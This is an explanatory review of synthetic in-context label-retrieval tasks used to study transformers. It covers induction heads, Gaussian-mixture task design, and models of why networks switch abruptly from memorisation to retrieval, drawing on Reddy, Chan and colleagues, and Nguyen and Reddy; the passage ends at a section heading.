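# Synthetic in-context retrieval tasks and what they explain about transformers

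## The task: labelled examples, a query and a label to retrieve

In a synthetic in-context retrieval task, a neural network receives a short list of labelled examples, followed by one more example whose label it has to supply. At least one of the labelled examples belongs to the same class as the last one, so the list contains the answer. Researchers use this task to study transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, because a transformer can get it right in two ways. It can find the matching example in the list and copy its label, or it can rely on what training has stored in its weights about which label goes with which class. With ordinary text it is often impossible to tell which of the two produced a given answer, but researchers can find out when they generate all the data themselves.

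An *item* is an input vector, its *label* is the answer that goes with it, and the *query* is the final item, whose label the network must predict. The *context* is everything before the query. *In-context learning* (ICL) means answering from information in the input, without changing the network's weights. *In-weights learning* (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training.

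The term "in-context learning" (ICL) also has a looser use. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note that some researchers measure ICL by how well a model does a task after seeing a few examples of it, while others measure how much better a model predicts late tokens of a passage than early ones. They use the second measure, comparing predictions of the 500th token with predictions of the 50th, and concede that it does not isolate any specific behaviour. Label retrieval is ICL in the sense of the first measure.

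### Attention and the induction head

A transformer turns each token in a sequence into a vector. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. The vectors have many dimensions, so one layer can write in directions that the others leave alone, and the information stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

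Attention heads move information between positions. A head takes the dot product of a vector computed from the current position with a vector computed from each position up to that point. The softmax function turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head adds the weighted sum of those positions' contents to the current position. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. Separate matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately. Most transformers also have multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position on its own.

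Two attention heads in different layers are enough for a simple kind of retrieval. In the sequence K 4 R 9 K, where letters are items and digits are labels, the correct continuation is 4.

1. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each token to the one just before it, going by position alone, and copies that token's content forward. The vector at 4 now holds "4" and, in separate directions, a trace of K. The vector at 9 holds "9" and a trace of R.
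2. In a later layer, an *induction head* compares the content of the final K with those traces. The trace at 4 matches, so the head attends to 4 and copies it to the end of the sequence, where it raises the probability of 4 as the output.

The order matters, since the token 4 carries no sign of having followed K until the previous-token head has done its work. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, who define the two heads in this way, showed how much the second layer is worth. They generated character sequences in which certain trigger characters always had the same successor within a sequence but a new one in the next sequence. After a trigger's first occurrence, a two-layer transformer predicted its successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same throughout training, and 95% when they changed from sequence to sequence. A one-layer transformer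 managed about 55%. (One layer can suffice if the experimenter packs each item and its label into a single token, because then there is nothing for a previous-token head to do.)

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calls the same two steps "pair construction" and "match and readout". It describes them for a variant that collects every token that has followed the current one and so gives a distribution of likely next tokens. Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour because they needed a definition that would work for large models, whose weights are much harder to read. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the probability of predicting it next. A head can pass this test without anyone having traced the previous-token head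 that feeds it.

### Retrieved or remembered

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) illustrates the trouble with natural text using the prompt "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny". A model may produce the same sensible continuation, "Susie", either by finding the earlier "Granny" in the context and copying the next word, or because "Granny Susie" appeared often in its training text.

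In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues wanted to measure how well various language models recall what they have just read. Raw text doesn't show which predictions require recall, so they used a rule of thumb. They counted a token as recall if it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the context and had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. Only 6.4% of tokens qualified, but they accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality between transformers and the attention-free networks in the comparison.

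Natural text can therefore support a statistical claim about recall, but the rule cannot confirm that a model retrieved any single answer from the context, because the model may have memorized the pair after far fewer than 1,250 exposures. This makes it much harder to take a network apart and see which component produced an answer. Repeating the experiment with one property of the text changed also takes a lot of compute. Arora and colleagues, for example, trained each of their main models on 10 billion tokens.

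### Associative recall and the Omniglot experiments

The retrieval half of the task is older than the transformer. Graves and colleagues, in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), called it associative recall. They showed a network a list of two to six items, each made of three random six-bit vectors, then repeated one item and asked for the item that followed it in the list. Their network with an external memory learned to do this almost perfectly within about 30,000 sequences, but an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, had not reached that level after a million.

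*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) used pairs of letters and digits, which is closer to the present form of the task. Given the string c9k8j3f1??c, the network should answer 9. An LSTM with 20 recurrent units got 61% of the test strings wrong, against 2% for a network of the same size with an added fast-changing memory. With 50 units the LSTM's error rate also fell to about 2%, so the test mostly measured how much a small network could hold. In both studies the pairings were new in every sequence, so remembering old ones did not help, and there was no need to ask whether a network had retrieved its answer from the current sequence or remembered it from earlier ones.

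Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, deliberately produced in-context learning. They used Omniglot, which contains 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence consisted of eight image-label pairs and a query image, and each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character occurred three times in the context. A second character also occurred three times, so that the network couldn't succeed by naming the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were chosen at random. A 12-layer transformer could therefore label the query in a bursty sequence correctly either by copying the label from the context or by recalling the label it had memorised during training. Because both strategies work,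 Chan and colleagues describe a network as having a *bias* towards one or the other.

To see which strategy a network had adopted, they built two test sets of the kind this report calls *evaluators*. Only one strategy can score well on each. To test ICL, they used two characters that the network had never seen, gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, and showed four drawings of each before the query. Guessing between the two labels gives 50% accuracy. To test IWL, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context. Guessing on this test is right about 1 time in 1,600.

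Increasing the share of bursty sequences or the number of classes produced more ICL and less IWL. ICL grew stronger when the number of classes rose from 100 characters to 1,600, and stronger still when rotating and flipping the images raised it to 12,800. That last gain may be partly due to images having several labels, since some characters look the same after a rotation or a flip, and Chan and colleagues found that giving a class several labels favours ICL by itself. To their surprise, more variety within a class also favoured ICL. Making the images harder to recognise hurt memorisation more than retrieval.

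In all of these experiments, one strategy gained at the other's expense. Language models have both, and Chan and colleagues suspected that the uneven frequency of words was responsible. In natural language, a word's frequency falls off roughly as a power of its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. They therefore made the frequency of the class at rank r proportional to 1/r^s, where s is the *Zipf exponent*. At s = 0 all classes are equally common, and the transformer showed strong ICL and no IWL. As s grew, ICL faded and the network memorised the ten most common classes. At s = 1 it did well at both. Chan and colleagues call it a coincidence that English also has an exponent of about 1, though the match makes the result attractive as an explanation of language models. They also warn that the best value may shift with the training set-up. The network did not memorise the rarer classes at any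 exponent, so when the two strategies coexisted, it used IWL for a few common classes and ICL for everything else.

In-context learning (ICL) depended on the architecture as well as the training data. Recurrent networks with the same depth and size as the transformers, trained on the same sequences, never performed above chance on the ICL test.

### The Gaussian version

Omniglot has a limited number of characters, the experimenter can't control how similar they are, and the network has to learn to process images before it can learn the retrieval task. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, replaced the drawings with random vectors. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the item-label format as common, and most of the work in the following sections uses it with random vectors.

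The network receives the sequence

x1, y1, x2, y2, …, xN, yN, query

and must name the query's label. Before training, the experimenter draws K class centres μ1, …, μK. Each centre has D components, which come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/D. An item of class k is its class centre plus noise, scaled back to a length of about 1:

x = (μk + εη) / √(1 + ε²)

Here η is a fresh noise vector from the same distribution as the centres, and ε is the *within-class spread*. Choosing one of several centres and adding Gaussian noise produces items from a *Gaussian mixture*. The experimenter also draws L label vectors and assigns each class to one of them, so some classes share a label when K is larger than L. The *burstiness* B is the number of times items of one class occur in the context.

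| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value in Reddy |
|---|---|---|
| N | item-label pairs in the context | 8 |
| K | classes in the training data | varied, for example 256, 512 or 1,024 |
| L | possible labels | 32 |
| D | dimensions of an item vector | 63 |
| B | items of one class per sequence | varied, for example 1 or 2 |
| ε | within-class spread | 0.1 |
| s | Zipf exponent | 0, all classes equally common |

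All the labels in a sequence occur equally often, so counting them doesn't help the network find the right one. Each token includes 65 extra numbers that mark its position. The sequence starts at a random one of the 65 available positions, which discourages the network from relying on absolute positions.

As with Omniglot, perfect memorisation and perfect retrieval both bring the training loss to zero, so telling them apart requires separate tests. Reddy's main ICL test draws entirely new class centres and gives them existing labels at random, so stored associations don't help. A second test keeps the familiar classes but swaps their labels within the context, and counts the swapped label as correct. The first test shows whether the network can retrieve at all. The second puts retrieval in conflict with memory, so a network that has acquired both could pass the first test and fail the second.

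To test IWL, Reddy samples the classes of the query and the context items independently, because a match is unlikely when K is much larger than N. With 512 equally common classes and eight items, about 1.5% of test sequences contain a match by chance, which hardly matters. With 1,024 classes and a Zipf exponent of 1, about 17% do, because the most common classes appear so often. On skewed data, it is cleaner to follow Chan and colleagues, who allowed no class to occur twice in a test sequence.

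### Why a dot product can find the match

Attention scores are dot products, so attention can solve the task only if items of the same class have larger dot products with each other than with items of other classes. This is easy to check by hand for D = 63 and ε = 0.1.

Take two items from different classes. Their dot product is a sum of 63 terms, each the product of two independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/63. Each term has mean 0 and variance (1/63)², so the sum has mean 0 and variance 1/63, which is a standard deviation of 0.126. For two items of the same class, with noise vectors η and η′, the dot product is

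(μ·μ + ε μ·η + ε μ·η′ + ε² η·η′) / (1 + ε²)

The first term averages 1 and the others average 0, which leaves 1/(1 + ε²) = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The raw figure varies by about 0.18 from class to class because random centres differ in length. The cosine of the angle between the two items, which ignores length, stays very close to 0.99.

A match at 0.99 is nearly eight standard deviations above the typical mismatch, and the highest of seven mismatches averages only about 0.17. The induction head still has to amplify this difference. Suppose a previous-token head has copied every item perfectly into its label, and consider only the eight labels. If the induction head used the raw dot products as scores, the right label would receive little more than a quarter of the attention, because softmax exponentiates the scores and e^0.99 is only 2.7. With the scores multiplied by 10, the right label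 typically gets more than 99%. Much of what training must do on this task is increase that multiplier.

### What the design buys, and what it costs

In the Gaussian task, the vectors go straight into the network, and the experimenter sets the number of classes (K), how common each one is (s) and how much its members differ (ε). A language model instead receives pieces of text cut by a program called a tokeniser, and no experimenter chose how often those pieces occur or how closely they resemble each other. In the Gaussian task, the experimenter also knows beforehand how accurate each strategy should be. With 32 equally common labels, a blind guess is right about 3% of the time, a random pick from eight different labels in the context is right 12.5% of the time, and retrieving the label of the matching example is right practically always. A network that stays around 12.5% on new classes has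 probably learned to pick a label from the context but not to find the right one.

Experiments on this task take little compute. Reddy's network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier, and Reddy ran every experiment from six random starting points. Repeated runs like these can show that a network reaches a solution from only some starting points.

Random Gaussian vectors also make the mathematics easier. When their dimension D is large, they are nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of order 1/√D. Bietti and colleagues rely on this to treat a weight matrix as a store of separate associations that barely interfere with one another. Gonon and colleagues chose Gaussian data partly for the same reason, and proved, under stated conditions, where gradient descent ends up in a simplified attention model.

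A network may still not learn the mechanism the experimenter intended. Gonon and colleagues list several ways this can happen. If the matching item has a different average from the other items, a network can pick it out without comparing anything with the query. If the possible matches form a fixed set, a network can memorise the set and retrieve only for its members. Bietti and colleagues found this second problem when they kept the triggers the same throughout training, and the induction head worked only for those triggers. This is why the evaluator with new classes is so important.

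Arora and colleagues observed that attention-free networks had solved earlier versions of associative recall perfectly but still lagged behind transformers at recall in real text. They attributed this gap to the design of those versions, which had a small vocabulary and one query per sequence, always in the same place. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances. The Gaussian task has an unlimited supply of items, but it still has only one query, at the end of the sequence.

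### Retrieval is not boundary-finding

Some papers on Gaussian mixtures and ICL concern a similar-sounding but different problem. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, give a network examples from two new classes in every prompt, labelled −1 and +1, and ask for the label of a query. The two classes can overlap, so the example nearest to the query may belong to the other class. The best answer is therefore a probability, which depends on the classes' centres and on how the points scatter around them.

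Copying a label is a poor strategy here. Shen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention instead learns to estimate the difference between the two centres by multiplying each item by its label and averaging the results over the whole context. It then compares the query with that estimate after correcting for the scatter. This is approximately linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The network needs no previous-token head, because each item shares a token with its label.

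In the boundary problem, every additional example improves the estimate, so the error shrinks as prompts get longer. In label retrieval, items from other classes are only distractors. A retrieving network still answers correctly when the matching pair is the only one in the prompt, but the network of Shen and colleagues would have to guess the position of two clouds from a single point.

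## A two-layer network that learns label retrieval abruptly

Chan and colleagues found which properties of the training data favour ICL, but they did not examine how their 12-layer transformer retrieved a label internally. Reddy ran similar experiments with Gaussian items and a network small enough to analyse. During training, this network improves slowly for a long time and then jumps to almost perfect retrieval. Reddy explains the jump with a formula for the loss that has only three parameters.

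### The network and the effects of its training data

The first of the network's two single-head attention layers turns the token vectors u1, …, un into

vi = ui + V1 Σ pij uj

where the sum runs over the tokens up to and including i, pij is the softmax weight that token i gives to token j, and V1 is a matrix that the network learns. The second layer does the same to the v's. Only the vector at the query's position goes on to the classifier, a three-layer MLP that gives each of the 32 labels a probability. A smaller classifier could not memorise every class perfectly, and a preference for retrieval might then have reflected nothing more than an inability to memorise.

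Reddy started from 1,024 equally common classes, one matching item per sequence (B = 1) and a within-class spread ε of 0.1, then varied one property at a time. Raising the number of classes K, the burstiness B or the spread ε strengthened ICL and weakened IWL. With a Zipf exponent s of 1, the network learned both, though it memorised only the common classes. Chan and colleagues had found the same main effects with Omniglot, so these effects do not depend on images or on a deep network.

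The small network does not reproduce one of Chan and colleagues' results. In most of their experiments, 90% of the training sequences were bursty and the rest random, and their transformer still learned to retrieve. When Reddy mixed in any share of random sequences, the small network always ended up memorising. Reddy expected this because pure retrieval fails whenever the context does not contain the answer, so it cannot bring the loss to zero. But the same is true of the Omniglot data, on which the transformer did learn to retrieve. Reddy did not test classes with several possible labels, or recurrent networks.

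To find out whether the network could learn both strategies, Reddy added sequences made of entirely new classes with random labels. Some training sequences then required retrieval and others required memory, and the network learned both. Reddy suggests that it learns the two strategies independently and at different speeds, and that learning stops once either of them has brought the loss close to zero.

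### A slow phase, then a jump

To study the jump, Reddy kept these new-class sequences in the training data because they make ICL appear sooner, which allowed more experiments. They make up 80% of the data in the run that Reddy shows in most detail. The explanation of the jump therefore comes from networks trained mostly on sequences that required retrieval, rather than on sequences they could solve by either retrieval or memory.

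Accuracy on new classes starts at the blind-guess rate of 1/32, rises slowly for a long time and then jumps to nearly 100%. Before the jump, the first layer spreads its attention evenly over the earlier tokens, and the second layer's attention has no visible pattern. Afterwards, the two layers form an induction head, in which each token in the first layer attends to the token just before it and the query in the second layer attends to the correct label.

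The slow improvement needs a separate explanation because it happens while attention still looks unstructured. Reddy proposed that the network first learns to pick one of the eight labels in the context at random, which raises its accuracy to 1/8. Reddy tested this by tracking four progress measures, each averaged over 1,000 test sequences.

| Progress measure | Reddy's abbreviation | When it rises |
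|---|---|---|
| Probability that the network names a label from the context | CLA | slow phase |
| Query's total attention to the labels, layer 2 | TLA2 | slow phase |
| Each token's attention to the previous token, layer 1 | ILA1 | at the jump |
| Query's attention to the correct label, layer 2 | TILA2 | at the jump |

The measures confirmed the guess. Their curves from the six runs also nearly coincide when aligned at the moment accuracy on new classes passes 50%.

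Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found the same sequence of events in a different set-up. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, they trained two-layer transformers with eight heads per layer on Omniglot images. Each context held two images with different labels, drawn from a set of five, and the labels changed from sequence to sequence. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, the result of guessing between the two labels in the context, and then rose suddenly to 99.99%.

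The order of events does not reveal what causes the jump. Reddy considered three possibilities:

- Learning to name labels from the context makes the query attend to the labels, and this attention leads to the induction head.
- Attention to the labels leads to the induction head, whether or not the network has learned to name them.
- Learning to name labels from the context leads to the induction head without any extra attention to the labels.

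Progress measures cannot separate the three possibilities. Singh and colleagues call them correlational, because a quantity can change at the right time without causing anything. Reddy therefore had to intervene to tell the possibilities apart.

### Replacing the attention layers with two or three numbers

Reddy built a minimal model in which each token has two separate compartments, one for its content and an empty one called the buffer. The model's attention depends on three trainable numbers:

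- β1 is the score that each token gives the previous token in layer 1, where all other tokens score 0. Layer 1 writes the resulting average of the tokens' contents into the buffer.
- α multiplies the dot product between the query's content and a token's buffer in layer 2. A large α makes the query attend to the label whose buffer holds a matching item.
- β2 is a bonus that every label receives in layer 2, whether or not it is the right one.

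These numbers replace six matrices with about 98,000 weights in total. The classifier is still a full three-layer network. It receives both the query's own content and whatever the second layer has retrieved. The query's content lets it memorise.

With all three numbers free to change, the four progress measures developed much as they had in the full network, but the jump came sooner, shortening the slow phase. Reddy then fixed β2 at 0, so that the query could no longer attend more to labels in general than to items, and the jump still happened. This counts against the first two possibilities, since both require extra attention to the labels. The classifier can start guessing among the labels in the context without that attention, because an even average of all the tokens already contains them.

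The two-parameter version also reproduced the effects of K, B, ε and s. An induction head with two adjustable numbers, together with a classifier that can memorise, is therefore enough to produce everything Reddy observed in the full network. Reddy concludes that the formation of an induction head drives the jump in that network too.

The reduction gives weaker support to that last step. The minimal model has an induction head built in, so it could not have revealed a different mechanism. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, showed that the outward behaviour can arise without attention. They trained plain MLPs on Reddy's task, and these also moved from IWL to ICL as the number of classes grew. As compute increased, the MLPs' loss levelled off at the value for guessing among the labels in the context before it approached zero. The main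 evidence for an induction head in Reddy's full network is therefore its attention patterns, in which both halves of the mechanism appear at the jump.

### The loss as three nested logits

To explain why the jump is so sudden, Reddy simplified the two-parameter model further, until the loss could be written as one formula. The formula contains three nested logits, which are scores that go into a softmax. It assumes B = 1, and its classifier is a single softmax layer with no access to the query's content, so the formula describes only retrieval.

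**Layer 1.** The correct label gives its own item a score of β1 and every other token a score of 0. The number of competing tokens depends on the label's place in the sequence, from 1 for the first label to 2N − 1 for the last. Reddy uses N, which is the average. The share of attention that reaches the right item is then

p = e^β1 / (e^β1 + N)

**Layer 2.** The query's score for the correct label is α times this share, so y = αp. The other 2N tokens, including the query itself, score 0. The correct label receives attention a, and every other token receives b:

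a = e^y / (e^y + 2N)

b = 1 / (e^y + 2N)

**Classifier.** The classifier receives the correct label's vector with weight a and the vectors of the other N − 1 labels in the context with weight b. Reddy leaves out the items, which add only noise. The classifier has its own learned vector for each label, and it scores a label by taking the dot product of this vector with what it has received. Let ζ be the dot product of a classifier vector with its own label, and ζ′ its dot product with any other label. The difference ξ = ζ − ζ′ then measures how well the classifier recognises labels. The scores are:

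- correct label: aζ + (N − 1)bζ′
- another label from the context: bζ + aζ′ + (N − 2)bζ′
- a label missing from the context: aζ′ + (N − 1)bζ′

The correct label leads each of the others in the context by z = (a − b)ξ, and each missing label by z′ = aξ. There are N − 1 of the former and L − N of the latter, so the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, is

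loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^−z + (L − N)e^−z′)

With N = 8, L = 32 and all three parameters at 0, the loss is log 32, or 3.47, which corresponds to a blind guess. At that point a = b, so a small increase in ξ leaves z at 0 and affects only z′. The classifier can learn to prefer the labels in the context over the missing ones, but it cannot yet tell the eight apart. The slope of the loss with respect to ξ is

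−(L − N) / (L(2N + 1)) = −24 / (32 × 17) ≈ −0.044

This slope is shallow because the query spreads its attention over 17 tokens, so only 1/17 of any improvement in ξ reaches the output. If ξ kept growing while attention stayed even, the loss would level off at log 8, or 2.08, where the network guesses among the labels in the context.

The slopes for α and β1 are 0 at the start. Attending to the correct label doesn't reduce the loss until the classifier can recognise labels, so α has no slope until ξ has grown. β1 affects the loss only through the product αp, so it has no slope until both ξ and α have grown. According to the formula, in the earliest part of training ξ grows in proportion to time t, α in proportion to t², and β1 in proportion to t⁴. When Reddy ran gradient descent on the formula, the three parameters rose in that order, and the loss curve showed the slow phase and the jump.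 A proof in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* later established the same order for a simplified transformer.

Once ξ and α are in place, a modest change in β1 has a very large effect. The following values come from the formula with α = 6 and ξ = 10, chosen only for illustration.

| β1 | Correct label's attention to its item (p) | Query's attention to the correct label (a) | Probability of the correct answer | Loss |
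|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 8% | 2.58 |
| 1 | 25% | 22% | 21% | 1.57 |
| 2 | 48% | 53% | 85% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 72% | 82% | 99% | 0.01 |

As β1 rises from 0 to 2, the label's attention to its item grows about fourfold. The second softmax and then the classifier's softmax exponentiate the result, and the loss falls by 94%. Reddy calls this steep part of the loss a cliff, and the slow growth of ξ brings the network to it.

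### When every label is in the context

The third possibility was that learning to name labels from the context leads directly to the induction head. Reddy tested this by making that skill useless. With L = N = 8 and B = 1, every context contains all eight labels, so picking a label at random from the context is no better than guessing among all the labels. In the formula, L − N becomes 0 and the initial slope on ξ disappears.

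Only two of the minimal model's six runs then found the in-context solution. The other four learned slowly and settled on a worse one. The full network had the same difficulty. Reddy tested several values of N and L and found that the full network learned to retrieve reliably when L was larger than N but not when the two were equal.

The formula explains both outcomes. When L = N, only z matters, and near the starting point it is approximately αξ/153, so the loss falls if α and ξ have the same sign. If both are positive, the network develops an induction head. If both are negative, the query attends to the correct label less than to any other token, and the classifier gives the lowest scores to the labels it receives most of. This also favours the correct label, but only weakly, because the lead z stays below |ξ|/16, whereas it can approach ξ in the positive case. The starting point is a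 saddle, a flat spot from which the loss falls in two opposite directions, and small random differences decide which way a run goes.

Labels missing from the context remove this ambiguity. Their term depends on z′ = aξ, and since a is always positive, a negative ξ would make the missing labels more likely than the correct one. Learning to guess among the labels in the context therefore pushes ξ in the positive direction before α has grown much. Reddy describes the slow phase as an intrinsic curriculum, an easy task that prepares the network for a harder one, and suggests that it may be necessary. The two successful runs show that the minimal model can succeed without it, though far less reliably.

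### How well the explanation holds up

The formula is phenomenological, meaning Reddy wrote it to capture the main features of the learning process and did not derive it from the full network's equations. It leaves out the randomness of training and the small overlaps between random vectors in 63 dimensions. It also assumes that only the correct label carries a trace of the matching item, although every later token carries one too while attention in layer 1 is still even.

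Treating all the labels alike causes a more visible problem. In the formula, the initial slope on ξ gets steeper as L grows, so more labels should shorten the slow phase. Singh and colleagues found that more labels delayed the jump in their network, and they traced the delay to the step that copies the label to the output. One likely reason is that a single ξ stands for L separate classifier vectors, so they all improve at once in the formula, whereas a real network has to learn each one.

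Independent work supports the central idea that several parts have to develop together. Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which makes a chosen part of the computation perfect from the start of training and lets the rest learn. When they clamped everything involved in finding the right label, the network learned to copy it smoothly. When they clamped only the attention to the previous token, learning still showed an abrupt jump. Reddy's formula also predicts this jump, because α and ξ would still depend on each other if β1 were already large. Singh and colleagues concluded that the previous-token step, the matching step and the copying step interact. They consider these a different set from Reddy's, but the three correspond closely to β1, α and ξ.

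It is less clear that the nested softmaxes cause the abruptness. Singh and colleagues also studied a toy problem in which three vectors must multiply to give a target. It contains no softmax, yet its loss plateaus and then drops suddenly, because no vector can improve much while the others are close to 0. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer without softmax in its attention to add neighbouring numbers in a list. Its loss also plateaued, with the model at a partial solution, and then dropped suddenly. Near its starting point, Reddy's formula has the same multiplicative structure as the toy problem, so the softmaxes may only steepen a drop that would have happened without them.

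The part of the network that delays learning may also vary from task to task. When Gopalani and Hu gave their network the finished attention pattern at the start, the plateau disappeared, but when they gave it the finished MLP, the plateau remained. In Reddy's account, the output end of the network has to learn first, and giving that part a head start should shorten the slow phase.

Language models may already have such a head start. Reddy notes that weight tying, a common technique in which a model uses the same vectors to read tokens and to predict them, would make ξ positive from the start and might make the slow phase unnecessary. In the formula, a positive ξ gives α a slope immediately, even when L = N. Reddy also warns that larger models may retrieve labels by other mechanisms. For example, ICL fades later in training in some larger transformers, but it did not in Reddy's runs. Reddy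 suggests that large language models acquire complex in-context abilities in a cascade, with each simple skill preparing the next, but these experiments did not test that conjecture.

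## Memorisation and retrieval as a race in a one-layer network

Chan and colleagues and Reddy both found that networks trained on more classes retrieve more and memorise less. One explanation is that a network of fixed size can store only so many labels, and once the training data contain more than that, retrieval is the only way left to reduce the loss. A rival explanation is that the network may have room for every label but need longer to store more of them. If it learns to retrieve in the meantime, little error remains for memorisation to correct.

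In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) tested the capacity explanation and favoured one based on learning speed instead. They calculated how long a small network takes to learn retrieval, measured how long it takes to memorise, and used the two times to predict the number of classes at which it switches from memorisation to retrieval.

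### A task for a single attention layer

In Nguyen and Reddy's version of the task, each token contains both an item and its label, so one attention layer is enough. The context holds N = 100 of these tokens, and the query follows with its label slot empty. Before training, the experimenters draw K items, each a random vector with D = 63 components, and give each a fixed random label of −1 or +1. Every class is a single vector, and the query is an exact copy of an item in the context.

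A three-layer MLP with 512-unit hidden layers takes the sum of the query token and the attention layer's output as input. The two evaluators follow the pattern of Chan and colleagues, and random guessing is correct half the time on both.

The network memorised and never learned to retrieve when K was well below 10,000, and it always learned to retrieve without memorising when K was well above that. The change was sharp. Near the threshold, which Nguyen and Reddy call K*, some runs memorised and others learned to retrieve, even though they differed only in their random seed. In the runs that learned to retrieve, accuracy on new items stayed at chance for a while and then jumped, much as it did in Reddy's two-layer network.

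### Two circuits whose outputs add up

To explain the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy built a minimal model on two assumptions:

1. Memory and retrieval work independently. The MLP sees only the query's item and produces one logit, and the attention layer produces another from the context. The model adds the two. If the sum is z, the label +1 gets probability 1 / (1 + e^−z).
2. Two numbers describe everything important about the attention layer. β multiplies the dot product between the query and each context item, and w multiplies the labels that attention collects.

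The attention layer's logit is then

z_att = w Σ pj ℓj

where ℓj is the label of item j and pj is its share of attention, which is proportional to e^(β xj·query). The number β does the job that α did in Reddy's two-layer model, and w does roughly the job of ξ.

Neither assumption follows from the equations of the full network, whose MLP takes the query and the attention output together as input and could mix them. Nguyen and Reddy call the model phenomenological and judge it by its results. When they trained it, it showed the same sharp threshold and the same jump as the full network.

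### How long retrieval takes to learn

In a space with very many dimensions, the query's dot product is 1 with its copy and 0 with every other item. The copy's share of the attention is therefore e^β / (e^β + N − 1), which is close to e^β/N early in training.

Even with β = 0, when attention is the same everywhere, the average label contains a faint clue. The right label is one of the 100 in the average and the other 99 are random, so on average the result leans towards the right label by 1/N. A positive w turns this clue into a slightly better prediction. While w and β are small, the loss is approximately

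loss ≈ (loss of the MLP alone) − (c1/N)(e^β w − c2 w²/2)

The term with e^β w is the benefit of the clue, and the term with w² is the harm from the noise from the other labels. The quantity c1 is the average probability that the MLP alone assigns to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards 0 as the MLP memorises. The quantity c2 also depends on the MLP, starting at about 1/2 and staying between 0 and 1.

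Gradient descent moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, which gives the learning equations

dw/dt = (c1/N)(e^β − c2 w)

dβ/dt = (c1/N) w e^β

If w and β both start at 0, w grows first, because the slope with respect to β is zero until w is positive. As β grows, it speeds up the growth of both, since e^β appears in both equations. This produces a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

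The two circuits share no weights, but they compete through c1. As the MLP memorises, c1 falls and retrieval develops more slowly. If c1 reaches 0 first, retrieval never develops. If the MLP cannot memorise everything, c1 stays above 0 and retrieval eventually develops. The attention layer initially changes the loss by only about 1/N, so it barely affects memorisation until retrieval suddenly appears.

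The equations also give the time this takes. Near the start, c2 w is small enough to ignore. Dividing one equation by the other then gives dw/dβ = 1/w, and if w starts at 0 and β at β0, it follows that w = √(2(β − β0)). Substituting this into the second equation leaves

dβ/dt = (c1/N) √(2(β − β0)) e^β

Integrating from β0 to infinity gives the condition for retrieval to appear:

2 ∫ c1 dt = √(2π) N e^−β0

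Suppose the experimenter draws new items at every step, so that there is nothing to memorise. Then c1 stays at 1/2, the left side is simply the elapsed time, and the retrieval time is

t_ICL ≈ 2.5 N e^−β0

The unit of time is an unknown number of training steps, so only ratios between times are meaningful. With twice as many pairs in the context, the network takes twice as long to learn retrieval. This time falls exponentially as the starting value β0 rises, so a run that starts at −0.25 takes about 1.6 times as long as one that starts at 0.25. If the starting values follow a bell curve, a few runs will take much longer than the rest.

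### How long memorisation takes

If the MLP is memorising, c1 falls and the integral 2 ∫ c1 dt grows more and more slowly. Let I_K be the integral's final value with K items. Retrieval develops only if t_ICL is smaller than I_K, so I_K serves as the time the MLP needs to memorise the data.

The two explanations differ in whether I_K is finite. If the MLP has too little capacity for K labels, c1 never reaches 0, so I_K is infinite and retrieval must win. If the MLP has enough capacity, I_K is finite and the faster circuit wins.

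No existing theory predicted how I_K grows with K, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training the MLP on its own with between 500 and 50,000 items. I_K was finite throughout this range, which includes the threshold of about 10,000, so lack of capacity cannot explain the switch in this network. They also found a memorisation law in which I_K is proportional to K^ν, with ν about 0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long to memorise.

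The threshold is the value of K at which the two times are equal. Setting K^ν proportional to N e^−β0 gives

K* ∝ N^(1/ν) e^(−β0/ν)

where 1/ν is about 1.43. Suppose N doubles from 100 to 200. Retrieval then takes twice as long to learn. For memorisation to take twice as long too, K has to grow by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7, so the threshold moves from about 10,000 items to about 27,000. A pure capacity limit would not move at all, because the number of labels an MLP can store does not depend on how many pairs the context holds.

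The law assumes that all items are equally common. Nguyen and Reddy argue that with a Zipf exponent of 1 or less, rare items that the MLP has not memorised dominate the loss, so retrieval should win. They cite Chan and colleagues in support, but those results fit only partly, because retrieval weakened as the exponent rose from 0.

### Six predictions tested on the original network

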